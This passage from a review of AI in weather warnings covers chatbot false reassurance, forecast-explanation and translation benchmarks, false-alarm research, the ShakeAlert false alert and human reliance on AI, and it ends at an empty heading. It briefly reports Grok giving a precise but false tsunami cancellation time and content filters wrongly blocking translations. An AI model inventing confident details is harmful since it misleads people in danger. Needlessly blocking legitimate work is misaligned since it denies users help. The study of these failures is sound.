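The labels are a bigger weakness. Fadurudeen built the system and was the only person to judge its answers. The names of the versions were hidden, but an answer that mentioned a specific warning obviously came from a version that could see it. A first yes-or-no pass found false reassurance in six of the production version's 66 answers (9.1%). Fadurudeen then wrote a seven-category scheme that no longer counted answers that named the hazard but played it down, and the rate fell to zero. Fadurudeen discloses this in the paper, along with the fact that Stormwise was competing for a prize.

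The main comparison still holds if playing down the hazard counts as false reassurance. The production version then has three cases in 66 (5%), and the neutral version without alerts has 33 in 69 (48%). The benefit of supplying alerts is therefore much better supported than the finding of zero cases.

An automatic check would have been far more misleading. A program that searched the answers for telltale phrases found only four of the 57 cases of false reassurance. In its results, telling the model to state its blind spot also appeared to cut the rate from 21.7% to 5.8%.

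The replay provides little evidence about the most dangerous weather. None of the 69 alerts was rated "extreme", the highest severity, and only nine were rated "severe". Twenty-one were coastal alerts and 11 were air quality alerts, while there were essentially no tornado alerts. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short warnings. Describing conditions as calm is a much smaller error during a fog advisory than during a tornado warning. A model that isn't given the alerts might do better when the current weather already looks threatening, or worse when the air is still calm ten minutes before the storm.

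Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's most capable model in October 2026, and the study provides no basis for ranking it against others. The experiment also differs from what happened in Hawaii because Fadurudeen withheld the alerts, whereas Grok cited sources and still got the facts wrong. To test for that kind of error, researchers would need to save the web pages and posts available during a real warning, including the outdated and false ones, and ask the same question many times using only that saved material.

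### Explaining a forecast

An AI model that has the right information can still describe it wrongly. *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) tests this with the discussions in which National Weather Service forecasters explain what weather they expect and why. The University of Virginia team paired 1,367,041 of these discussions, from 117 locations, with maps from the main American global weather model. Each map shows average conditions over the next two days, with a yellow box around one office's area, and the AI model has to write the discussion for that area.

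The researchers' scoring program finds each mention of high or low pressure, notes the place that goes with it, and looks for a counterpart in the forecaster's text. The score is

score = match × coverage

Coverage is the share of pressure systems mentioned in the two texts that have a counterpart in the other text. The match compares the balance of highs and lows among those systems, and is 1 if the balance is the same. The score is the match multiplied by coverage. In one example, half the systems had counterparts and all of those were highs, so the match was 1, coverage was 0.5 and the score was 0.5.

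For Columbia, South Carolina, the forecaster described a ridge (high pressure) but a model described a trough (low pressure), so the new score gave its answer zero. Standard measures of text similarity barely distinguished that answer from a correct one for Tucson. The same answer also mentioned an inch of snow, which the model could not have seen on the map. The new score didn't penalise that either, because it covers only one kind of weather feature at a time.

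| Source of the discussion | Score for one office's area | Score for all areas together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on past discussions | 0.263 | 0.629 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.201 | 0.669 |
| Random old discussion from the same place and month | 0.201 | 0.681 |
| Llama 3.2 without the map | 0.175 | 0.569 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than a discussion written for different weather in an earlier year. A small, specially trained model did better for individual areas, but no model beat the old discussions for the country as a whole.

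But the test may be unfair to Gemini. Old discussions use the same local place names and phrasing as the new ones, and a model loses points for mentioning a real feature that the forecaster left out. The map's shading is also described as three-day rainfall in the prompt printed in the paper, but as temperature in the paper's description of the maps. If the models received that prompt, the map was mislabeled for them. When another Gemini model graded the discussions for meteorological accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.42 out of 1, against 0.24 for the old discussions. Its score was still below the 0.5 that the grading scale assigns to a partly correct answer.

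*Can AI Explain the Weather?* (UVA Research News, 2026) quotes Higgins as saying that language that only sounds plausible isn't enough for weather forecasting. The results support this, but they are weak evidence about how well a newer frontier model would explain a correctly labelled map.

Warnings also have to tell people what to do. *CrisiText* (2025) found that models trained to write warnings could describe the threat correctly but struggled with the safety advice unless they had the official American guidelines. *CrisiLangs* (2026) extended this kind of test to five languages and measured which messages people preferred. Preference is a limited measure because a reader may well prefer a clearly written message that gives the wrong instruction.

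### Translating a warning

About 68.8 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home, though many of them speak English well. The National Weather Service started an AI translation programme in 2021 and later chose the company LILT to supply the system. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, corrected the system's Spanish drafts of hurricane bulletins. The system learned from each correction and reused sentences that people had already approved. Translating a public hurricane advisory took 45 minutes to an hour before the programme and five to seven minutes in 2023.

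LILT's own measure, which compares the system's word predictions with the human editor's choices, rose from an estimated 65% to 99%. This doesn't mean that 99% of warnings were translated correctly. If one word in a hundred is wrong, a 200-word warning contains two wrong words, and one of them could be a direction such as "east".

The measure also doesn't cover the most urgent messages. When there is no time for a person to check a warning, the service uses Instant Translate, for which LILT doesn't calculate that score. The service therefore developed its own check, called back translation, in which a separate model translates the Spanish back into English and software compares the result with the original.

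Back translation can give a good translation a low score. For the title "Tropical Weather Outlook", the system produced exactly the Spanish that human translators prefer. Translated back into English, this became "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics", which scored 6.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases. A score below 15 suggests a bad translation. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues note that BLEU is unreliable for such short phrases, and they also use other measures. They report no error rate for warnings translated without human review.

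By June 2025, 30 local offices and the National Hurricane Center were taking part. The translations carry a notice that they may contain errors and omissions, and that the English text is the authorised version. This notice is little help to someone who can't read English. Omissions are especially hard to notice, because a translation can read smoothly even when its most important sentence is missing.

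Other companies' software can also garble a correct message. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the Hurricane Center posted a warning in Spanish about *marejada ciclónica*, or storm surge. Facebook's automatic translation showed some English speakers a warning about "cyclonic dizziness".

Spanish is one of the easier languages for AI models to translate. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and other systems on pandemic information in 36 languages. All of them translated the major languages well, though some scores were so high that the models may have seen the test sentences in training. Results were much worse for languages with little written material online, especially for translations from English, which warnings would need. Google Translate usually beat the language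 models on these languages. GPT-5.4 and Gemini answered in Sorani Kurdish when asked for Kurmanji, a different dialect. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some of the GPT models' translations.

A translation can also get the details right but lose the urgency. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compared how urgent people and a language model rated 100 emergency scenarios translated into 29 languages. People's ratings stayed consistent across languages, while the model rated one scenario anywhere from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language. The model was a version of Llama 3.2, a small, old model that officially supports only eight languages, so a frontier model might do much better. Translation errors may also explain some of the variation.

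None of these translation scores measures whether readers would do the right thing. *Translating Under Pressure* (2026) tested simplified English warnings for foreigners living in Italy and found that some information still went missing. The paper notes that it didn't check whether readers could act on the warnings, and it recommends showing such messages to people who speak English as a second language and asking what they would do next.

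## How the public responds to false alarms and missed events

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, a response researchers call the cry wolf effect. Roulston and Smith assumed this effect in their model of compliance, but attempts to measure it have produced conflicting results.

### Casualties where false alarms are common

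Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after adjusting for how often tornadoes struck, how strong they were and how much notice people had.

Deaths are the outcome that matters most, and counting them doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But casualty records don't show what people did when the warning came. Something else about an area could also raise both its false alarm ratio and its death toll. The Southeast, for example, has many weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to warn of accurately, and many mobile homes, which give little protection. A regression can separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of these other factors only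 if it includes good data on all of them.

### What people remember doing

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done, within a month after each of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They also looked up the recent false alarm ratio in each county.

People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The coefficient for sheltering compared with doing nothing was −0.049 per percentage point, so a ratio ten points higher multiplies the odds of sheltering by e^(−0.49), or 0.61. If someone had a 50% chance of sheltering in one county, they would have about a 38% chance in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

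Yet most of these people thought false alarms were rare. About 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the true ratio in most of the areas was above 50%. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they acted. This is odd for a cry wolf effect, which is supposed to depend on people noticing false alarms. The weather service doesn't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false, and people disagree about what "false alarm" means. About 41% described it as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35% as a warning issued without good cause, and 7% as a test or malfunction.

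People may have a sense of the false alarm ratio without being able to state it. The ratio may also reflect other differences, such as weaker or more distant storms, because the analysis didn't adjust for storm strength or distance. The effective sample is also smaller than 804, because the respondents lived in only 17 counties. With 47 interviews per event and an illustrative correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' answers, the earlier formula for clustered data gives the equivalent of about 244 independent interviews. Only 11% of the numbers called produced an interview. Trainor and colleagues also urge significant caution.

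Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast, about a quarter of whom lived in mobile homes. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were or whether they had protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action. Lim and colleagues conclude that worries that false alarms make the public complacent may be overblown.

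Their larger sample doesn't settle the matter, because the counties' false alarm ratios differed too little. The average was about 87%, and some 30% of respondents lived in counties where no warning in the previous five years had led to an observed tornado. The ratio is also crude enough that it could hide a real effect, since a county with no tornado gets 100% whether it had two warnings or 20. However, the number of warnings a county had received didn't predict protective action either, and that result is harder to attribute to a crude measure.

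### Experiments with repeated false alarms

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. One version of the computer recommended salting 45 times, with 29 false alarms (64%). A more cautious version recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). People followed the cautious version less often and trusted it less, though Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes the effect as moderate.

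The ratio rose by only four points, but nine of the 11 extra recommendations were false alarms and only two came before a freeze. Lowering a warning threshold usually has this result, because the cases it adds are the least likely. Lim and colleagues found that reducing false alarms below 64% didn't significantly improve compliance. Stating the probability helped more, according to the title of PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

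In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested how students responded to stated probabilities when real money was at stake. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens, worth 10 cents. In the version most like a warning, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of loss was above 75%. Some students saw the chance of loss, some saw only advice on whether to pay or take the risk, some saw both, and some saw neither.

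| Information given | Paid when protection was worth it | Took the risk when it wasn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 22% | 77% |
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Advice without probabilities was good at stopping people from paying for protection they didn't need but much worse at getting them to protect themselves. Part of the reason was a cry wolf effect, in which wrong forecasts made students less likely to follow later alarms, especially when they saw only advice. For a student with an 80% chance of following the next alarm, Bolton and Katok's statistical model estimates that ten more wrong forecasts by the same point in the game would reduce that chance to about 70% if the student sees probabilities and 61% if the student sees only advice. Their count of wrong forecasts includes both false alarms and misses, where students lost after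 being advised to take the risk.

In a second study, some students learned how the advice was calculated, but this was no substitute for giving them the probability. A warning service that wants people to act after many false alarms should therefore consider giving the probability along with the instruction. But the students stood to lose 10 cents, at odds that averaged 50%, so the result may not apply to a family deciding whether to wake the children for a tornado that will probably miss them.

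### Why the results differ

Participants in the experiments learned the outcome after every forecast, so they knew about each false alarm. A resident who hears a tornado siren may never learn whether the tornado passed five miles away or didn't form. This could explain why false alarms matter in the laboratory while surveyed residents barely notice them.

False alarms are easier to notice when a whole town can see that nothing happened. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation alarm repeatedly went off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the experimental results.

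The cry wolf effect is probably real where people notice the errors and protecting themselves takes money or effort. Its size for tornado warnings is unknown. Even a large effect wouldn't prove that forecasters should warn less often, because without better forecasts, fewer false alarms mean more missed tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters raised their threshold for warnings, which reduced false alarms but left more tornadoes without a warning and gave people less notice. Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms because death tolls are higher where false alarms are common.

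### Missed events and single mistakes

Missed events can damage trust too. Trainor and colleagues describe research by Ripberger and colleagues (2015) that linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service. In that research, people who trusted the service less also had a weaker intention to respond next time.

*From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people about emergency phone alerts after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. An evacuation alert that officials had sent to the whole county by mistake had little effect on trust. The unhappiest people were those who had to evacuate but got their alert late or not at all. People who had received more alerts had more trust, but the alerts may not be the reason, because these people may have been closer to the fires and had more reason to be grateful.

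A false alarm in Israel in October 2024 allowed a cleaner comparison. The country's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Because the alert covered only part of the country, *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) could compare people who received it with people who hadn't. Most of the 1,043 people surveyed were still willing to follow earthquake alerts, although they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts. They had lived through a year of near-daily missile alerts, so they may not be typical. The survey also measured only what people said they would do after one false alarm, so it doesn't show how they would respond to repeated ones.

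### What needless protection costs

"Cry wolf" studies leave out what people lose directly by acting on a false alarm, which is mostly time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. If three quarters of that time was under false alarms, they cost about $2 billion a year. This overstates the loss, since many people carry on as normal during a warning. The weather service has also since stopped warning whole counties at once, so each warning covers fewer people.

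The estimate values an hour at about $11.50, so half an hour in a basement costs about $6. When American government agencies decide how much to spend on safety, they typically value preventing a death at $12.5 million. At that value, sheltering is worthwhile if it cuts a person's chance of dying by more than about one in two million. For the country as a whole, $2.7 billion is equivalent to the value of preventing about 216 deaths. These comparisons are rough because the dollar values come from different years, and they leave out injuries.

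People can also get hurt while taking shelter, for example by falling on the way. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* uses injuries during missile attacks in Israel to estimate the harm that unnecessary earthquake alerts might cause. Waiting for more certainty before sending an alert would prevent some of this harm but leave people less time to take cover in a real earthquake.

A false alarm does more economic harm when it closes a site to visitors than when it sends people to a basement for half an hour. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies machine-learning forecasts to past activity at five volcanoes. In its main calculation, each false alarm costs $0.5 million, and each missed eruption has a 20% chance of causing a $20 million loss. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, as much as eight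 false alarms. On those assumptions, acting on the forecasts at Whakaari in New Zealand would have cut total costs by about 36% between 2010 and 2020.

One estimate is that losses at Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, would have fallen by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. At $0.5 million each, 40 false alarms would cost $20 million, cancelling out the benefit of preventing one $20 million loss, so the estimate must use a higher loss or cheaper false alarms. Valuing the 63 deaths at New Zealand's official figure of $2.7 million each would give a loss of about $170 million and a saving of 88%. On those figures, the closures would be worth their cost if they prevented more than about 12% of the loss.

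Ardid and colleagues made these calculations after the eruptions, and only one eruption tested the forecasts at Ontake. The calculations also depend on people continuing to comply. Officials can close a mountain trail even if hikers no longer believe the alerts, but they can't make people go down to their basements for a tornado. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, where no eruption in the test period hurt anyone, acting on the forecasts had cost more than doing nothing by the end of the period. A warning service in that position might struggle to defend its budget, even if its policy was right.

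### An earthquake that didn't happen

Just after 8 am on December 4, 2025, people in northern California received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on. ShakeAlert, the automated system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast, had reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that did not happen.

The automatic summary by ShakeAlert (2025) lists five stations that contributed to the final message, none within 100 kilometres of the supposed epicentre. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces three of the false readings to faulty communications between Reno and the data centres. A fourth station had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals weren't sufficient.

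Requiring several stations to agree protects against unrelated faults but not against a shared one. If each of three stations independently gives a false reading one time in 1,000, all three will do so at once only one time in a billion. But if a single communications fault can affect all three, and it happens one time in 1,000, requiring agreement doesn't protect against it. An AI system that checks several websites has the same weakness if they all copied from one source.

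Accounts differ on the timing of the correction. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reports that the USGS took the earthquake off its website moments later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports that the alert was cancelled about an hour after it went out. Both could be true, since removing the earthquake from the website wouldn't notify the people who had received the alert. Meanwhile, at least one television station had reported the earthquake as real, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. Operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations, and the detailed explanation came 40 days later.

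An earthquake alert is useful only if people act within seconds, so there is no time for a person to check it first, and a correction would come too late to prevent the first response. A tornado or flood forecast usually leaves at least a few minutes for checking, so the argument for sending earthquake alerts automatically doesn't necessarily apply to a chatbot's flood warning.

The direct cost of the false alert was probably small. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that it was unclear how many phones received it (*ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California*). If a million people each lost two minutes, the time would be worth about $385,000 at the rate used for tornado warnings. But the alert also put public confidence at risk. In a letter to the USGS, members of Congress asked how the system decides when to send an alert (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin,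 2025).

ShakeAlert's operators described the alert as the system's first completely false one, after more than 170 real alerts since 2019. That is a false alarm ratio of about 0.6%. However, *The Government’s Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, 2026) reports that ShakeAlert had a precision of 30% on earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 and above, compared with 79% for a new fibre-optic method. Precision is one minus the false alarm ratio, so ShakeAlert's ratio in that comparison was 70%. The two figures probably measure different errors. The operators counted alerts for earthquakes that didn't exist, while the comparison tested whether the system could quickly identify an earthquake as large. Someone who takes cover from a real but harmless tremor might consider the alert a false alarm or taking cover a reasonable precaution.

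In June 2026 the same system alerted more than a million people in northern California to a real earthquake, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2026). This figure shows that the alerts arrived, but not how many people took cover or whether those who had received the false alert were slower to do so.

### Many cheap, local alerts

An AI system could send a separate alert to every street at almost no cost, and at much lower probabilities than a forecaster would. No one appears to have measured how the public would respond to such alerts over several years. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* found that a chatbot often raised minor alarms on quiet days, but it makes no claim about how users react to them.

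The closest evidence comes from studies of people working with automated alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and cites studies in which the resulting false alarms reduced trust and slowed responses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes some driving simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings, and others in which compliance hardly changed. In its own experiment, people ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. A driver may hear several such alarms in an hour, so these results may not apply to someone who gets a flood alert once a month.

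The following is inference. More local alerts could reduce false alarms if the forecasts were precise enough, because people outside the danger area would no longer receive them. Without that precision, alerts for smaller areas would be wrong more often. Suppose one tornado warning in four is correct and the tornado crosses 2% of the warned area. On average, a house in that area would be hit after one warning in 200. If each house received the same warning as a personal alert, residents would find it wrong 99.5% of the time.

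Personal alerts might also make errors easier to notice. A resident can't easily check a warning for half a county, but they can see whether a flood forecast to reach their street at 4:10 has arrived. Conditions would then be more like those in the experiments, where people saw every false alarm and compliance fell. Giving the probability might reduce that fall, as it did for Bolton and Katok's students, but nobody knows whether that would work at the very low probabilities that apply to one house.

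Alerts take up people's time even when they are free to send. If a million people received 20 unnecessary alerts a year and spent five minutes on each, the lost time would be worth about $19 million, or between one and two deaths at the US value of a statistical life. The system could make up for that loss by preventing two deaths a year that official warnings wouldn't have prevented.

An app's false alarms do more harm if people who tire of its alerts also start ignoring official ones. The Israeli respondents judged false earthquake and missile alerts differently, so people don't necessarily treat all alerts alike. But an AI tornado alert would be about the same hazard as the weather service's warning, and might arrive on the same phone with a similar sound.

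## Whether forecasters and the public rely on AI too much

People can die if they ignore a correct alert (under-reliance) or believe a wrong all-clear (over-reliance). Surveys of trust can't separate these mistakes, because that requires knowing whether the advice was right and what the person did with it.

| | Person followed the advice | Person overruled the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice was right | Good decision | Under-reliance |
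| Advice was wrong | Over-reliance | Good decision, if the person's own judgement was better |

To fill in this table, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the advice. Otherwise they can't tell a forecaster who already agreed with the AI from one who changed their answer to match it. A single probability is rarely right or wrong, so for probabilities they would compare average scores for the AI's forecast, the person's first judgement and the final forecast. People have relied on the AI too much if the final forecast scores worse than their first judgement, and too little if it scores worse than the AI's forecast.

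### What a human check adds

Requiring a person to approve every AI forecast or warning before it goes out, a common proposal, would not catch every error. People were already in charge when the Missoula weather office posted a map with two invented towns. In Alabama, the emergency manager who published the inaccurate hurricane graphic was the person who would have had to approve it.

Human checks also introduce errors. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 all-clears, of which 10 are wrong. A forecaster catches five of the 10 but also overrules 20 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 10 to 25. The check may still be worthwhile. If protection costs 1 and an unprotected event costs 20, each error caught saves 19 and each needless warning costs 1. The five catches then save 95, and the 20 needless warnings cost 20.

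When the forecaster's job is to cancel false alarms, errors can fall while total harm rises. Suppose the system issues 100 tornado warnings, of which 25 are correct, and the forecaster cancels 20 false alarms and two correct warnings. Errors fall from 75 to 57. But if a missed tornado counts as 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cancellations prevent 20 units of harm and add 38. An agency that reported only the drop in errors would count this as a success.

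Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, cite a large body of research that typically doesn't find that people and AI do better together than either does alone. Floods may be an exception. Yang and colleagues cite recent comparisons in which systems that involved human forecasters consistently beat machine-learning models working alone, even when the rainfall data contained large errors. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of a forecaster's changes. Yang and colleagues also say that such changes are hard to evaluate rigorously because they rest on experience that forecasters rarely write down. Their own system, CHA-Flood, stops three times for an expert's approval, but that doesn't show that the expert will catch a mistake.

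A weather service could measure the effect by saving each AI draft before anyone edits it, then scoring both the draft and the final forecast. No one appears to have published such a comparison for forecasts drafted by a language model. The closest evidence comes from hurricane forecasting, where official forecasters could see the output of DeepMind's model. Judged by the results, they relied on it too little in 2025 for Atlantic storm positions up to three days ahead, but copying its wind forecasts in the eastern Pacific would have meant relying on it too much. They could hardly have known this in advance because 2025 was the first season they used the model, so relying on it too little may still have been reasonable at the time.

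### What makes forecasters trust AI guidance

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022 about new AI tools. Each forecaster saw one of two specialised products, one that predicted large hail and one that predicted the type of storm. The forecasters rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, read six pieces of information about it and rated it again.

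The forecasters' first trust ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three declined to give one because they knew too little. Figures on past accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16, more than any other information that both groups saw. The other two found too little detail to interpret the figures. Learning who had developed the product raised trust for 11, partly because the team included people with forecasting experience.

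Several forecasters said they trust a tool only after using it repeatedly themselves. One said of a favourite model, "I know its weaknesses. I know what it's good at". A forecaster who knows that a model always puts storms too far east can correct for the error. Such knowledge of a chatbot goes out of date when the developer replaces the language model behind it.

Personal experience is also a small sample when the events are rare. A tool that works on ten dangerous days in a row could still fail on about one in four such days. Forecasters told Cains and colleagues that they have more information than they can look at, and that they have the least time to study how a product works during major events. Some test new tools on past storms to see whether the tools would have helped.

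Many forecasters also trusted a product more when its output matched their own understanding of how storms develop. This comparison is a good way to catch absurd output, but it could lead them to reject a correct forecast when their own understanding is wrong. It also misses mistakes that the forecaster and the tool share.

The label "AI" seems to matter little to professionals. Cains and colleagues described a product as AI to some forecasters and as new guidance to others, and found no meaningful difference in how they assessed it. For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters between 2021 and 2023. They found that the label didn't count against a product and made some forecasters more excited about it. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* describes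 a survey at the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed, which found few differences in how forecasters and researchers judged machine-learning products and traditional ones.

All these studies measured opinions of specialised tools, mostly before ChatGPT existed. None tested whether forecasters followed good guidance and rejected bad guidance during a storm.

### Forecasting with a good assistant or a bad one

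Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, measured how accurate people were with a language model's help. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights worldwide on December 31. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that wasn't allowed to make forecasts.

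The table gives each group's average error, scaled so that questions in different units count alike. Lower is better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good practice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the good assistant and the overconfident one, improved people's forecasts, and the difference between them was not significant across all six questions. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result. Without it, the good assistant cut the average error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues made that comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

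Even a deliberately bad adviser helped. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of flights, its answer was 46% too high, yet the people who used it did much better on that question than the control group. A likely explanation is that many people had no idea of the right order of magnitude. An answer that is 46% too high greatly helps someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of 100. The study found no consistent sign that less skilled forecasters gained more, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but it measured skill with a few short tasks.

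The overconfident assistant did not make its users more accurate on the questions it answered worst. Its direct estimate of the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean was 471% too high, and its users were about as inaccurate as the control group. Its estimate of the dollar-rouble exchange rate was 70% too high, and its users had a larger average error than the control group.

The experiment can't show how often people relied too much on the assistant, because they had it open from the start and made no forecast before using it. It also had no group working without AI. For weather, the result probably applies better to the public than to professionals. A mediocre estimate may help someone who has never thought about flood levels, but a river forecaster already has a better one.

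### Why people miss an AI's errors

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour a system's output over other evidence. It includes acting on the system's wrong advice and missing a danger because the system didn't flag it.

People can believe wrong advice if it is well expressed. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Specific details may also make a false answer more convincing, such as the exact time, 3:23 pm, that Grok gave for a tsunami cancellation that never happened.

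People find it hard to keep looking for errors that are rare. If one AI-written warning in 100 contains a mistake and a forecaster checks ten per shift, a mistake will come up about once every ten shifts. After weeks of correct warnings, the forecaster may start to skim. More accurate systems could make this worse, since people would have less practice at finding errors and less reason to expect them. A service could measure how well its staff catch errors by occasionally inserting a known mistake into a practice warning.

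Time pressure should add to the problem. On the night of the Kentucky tornado, staff had to read the radar and rewrite warnings at once. In those conditions, a ready-made draft would be especially welcome, and staff would be less likely to check it carefully. No one appears to have tested weather forecasters on AI drafts with and without a deadline, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Experts can also lose, or never acquire, the skill needed to check AI forecasts. According to Yang and colleagues, training a qualified flood forecaster usually takes years of field experience. If AI handles the routine forecasts, new staff will have fewer chances to learn from ordinary floods before they have to judge an extreme one. This long-term risk is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. Some forecasters interviewed by Wirz and colleagues worried that AI could replace them or remove them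 from the process, though they were also strongly committed to using whatever tools gave the best forecasts.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

Agreement between a forecaster and an AI system is reassuring only if they could have been wrong for different reasons. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no calls. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong in 1.2% of the cases where they agree. If half of each one's errors come from a shared fault, such as bad data from the same weather model, the figure rises to 5.8%.

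Byun and Wilder work out when someone can be sure of gaining from an AI whose accuracy they don't know. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is

γ < δ(1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the person's own forecasts already explain. The person must also set two limits. δ is the lowest covariance that the AI's forecasts might have with the truth, and γ is the highest covariance that its errors might have with the person's own. If a forecaster's predictions explain half the variation in river levels, γ has to be less than half of δ. If they explain 90%, γ has to be less than a tenth of δ.

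A skilled forecaster can therefore count on little improvement from an untested AI that tends to make the same mistakes. This condition is strict because the AI must improve the forecast in every case the forecaster considers possible. Once the forecaster knows how accurate the AI is and how much their errors overlap, any information it adds can help.

Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model forecasts on existing benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated, which makes it harder for people and models to correct each other. Asking the model to focus on factors that people might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. The benchmarks covered general forecasting and social science, so the correlation in weather forecasting could be larger or smaller.

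Asking a second chatbot may not help much either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 past forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77. By the earlier formula for clustered data, three forecasts with errors this correlated are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

Spiro concludes that the models share the same faults, but part of the correlation between their errors comes from the questions. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no sources. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a stronger sign of shared faults.

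The models may have learned some of these biases from people. Before ChatGPT, human errors varied across five subject areas in much the same way as the models' errors (correlation 0.87), though five data points are very few. Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT appeared. The crowd's forecasts showed no detectable shift towards the models' answers. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it used forecasts from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters would have had much experience with it.

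### Public trust in alerts written by AI

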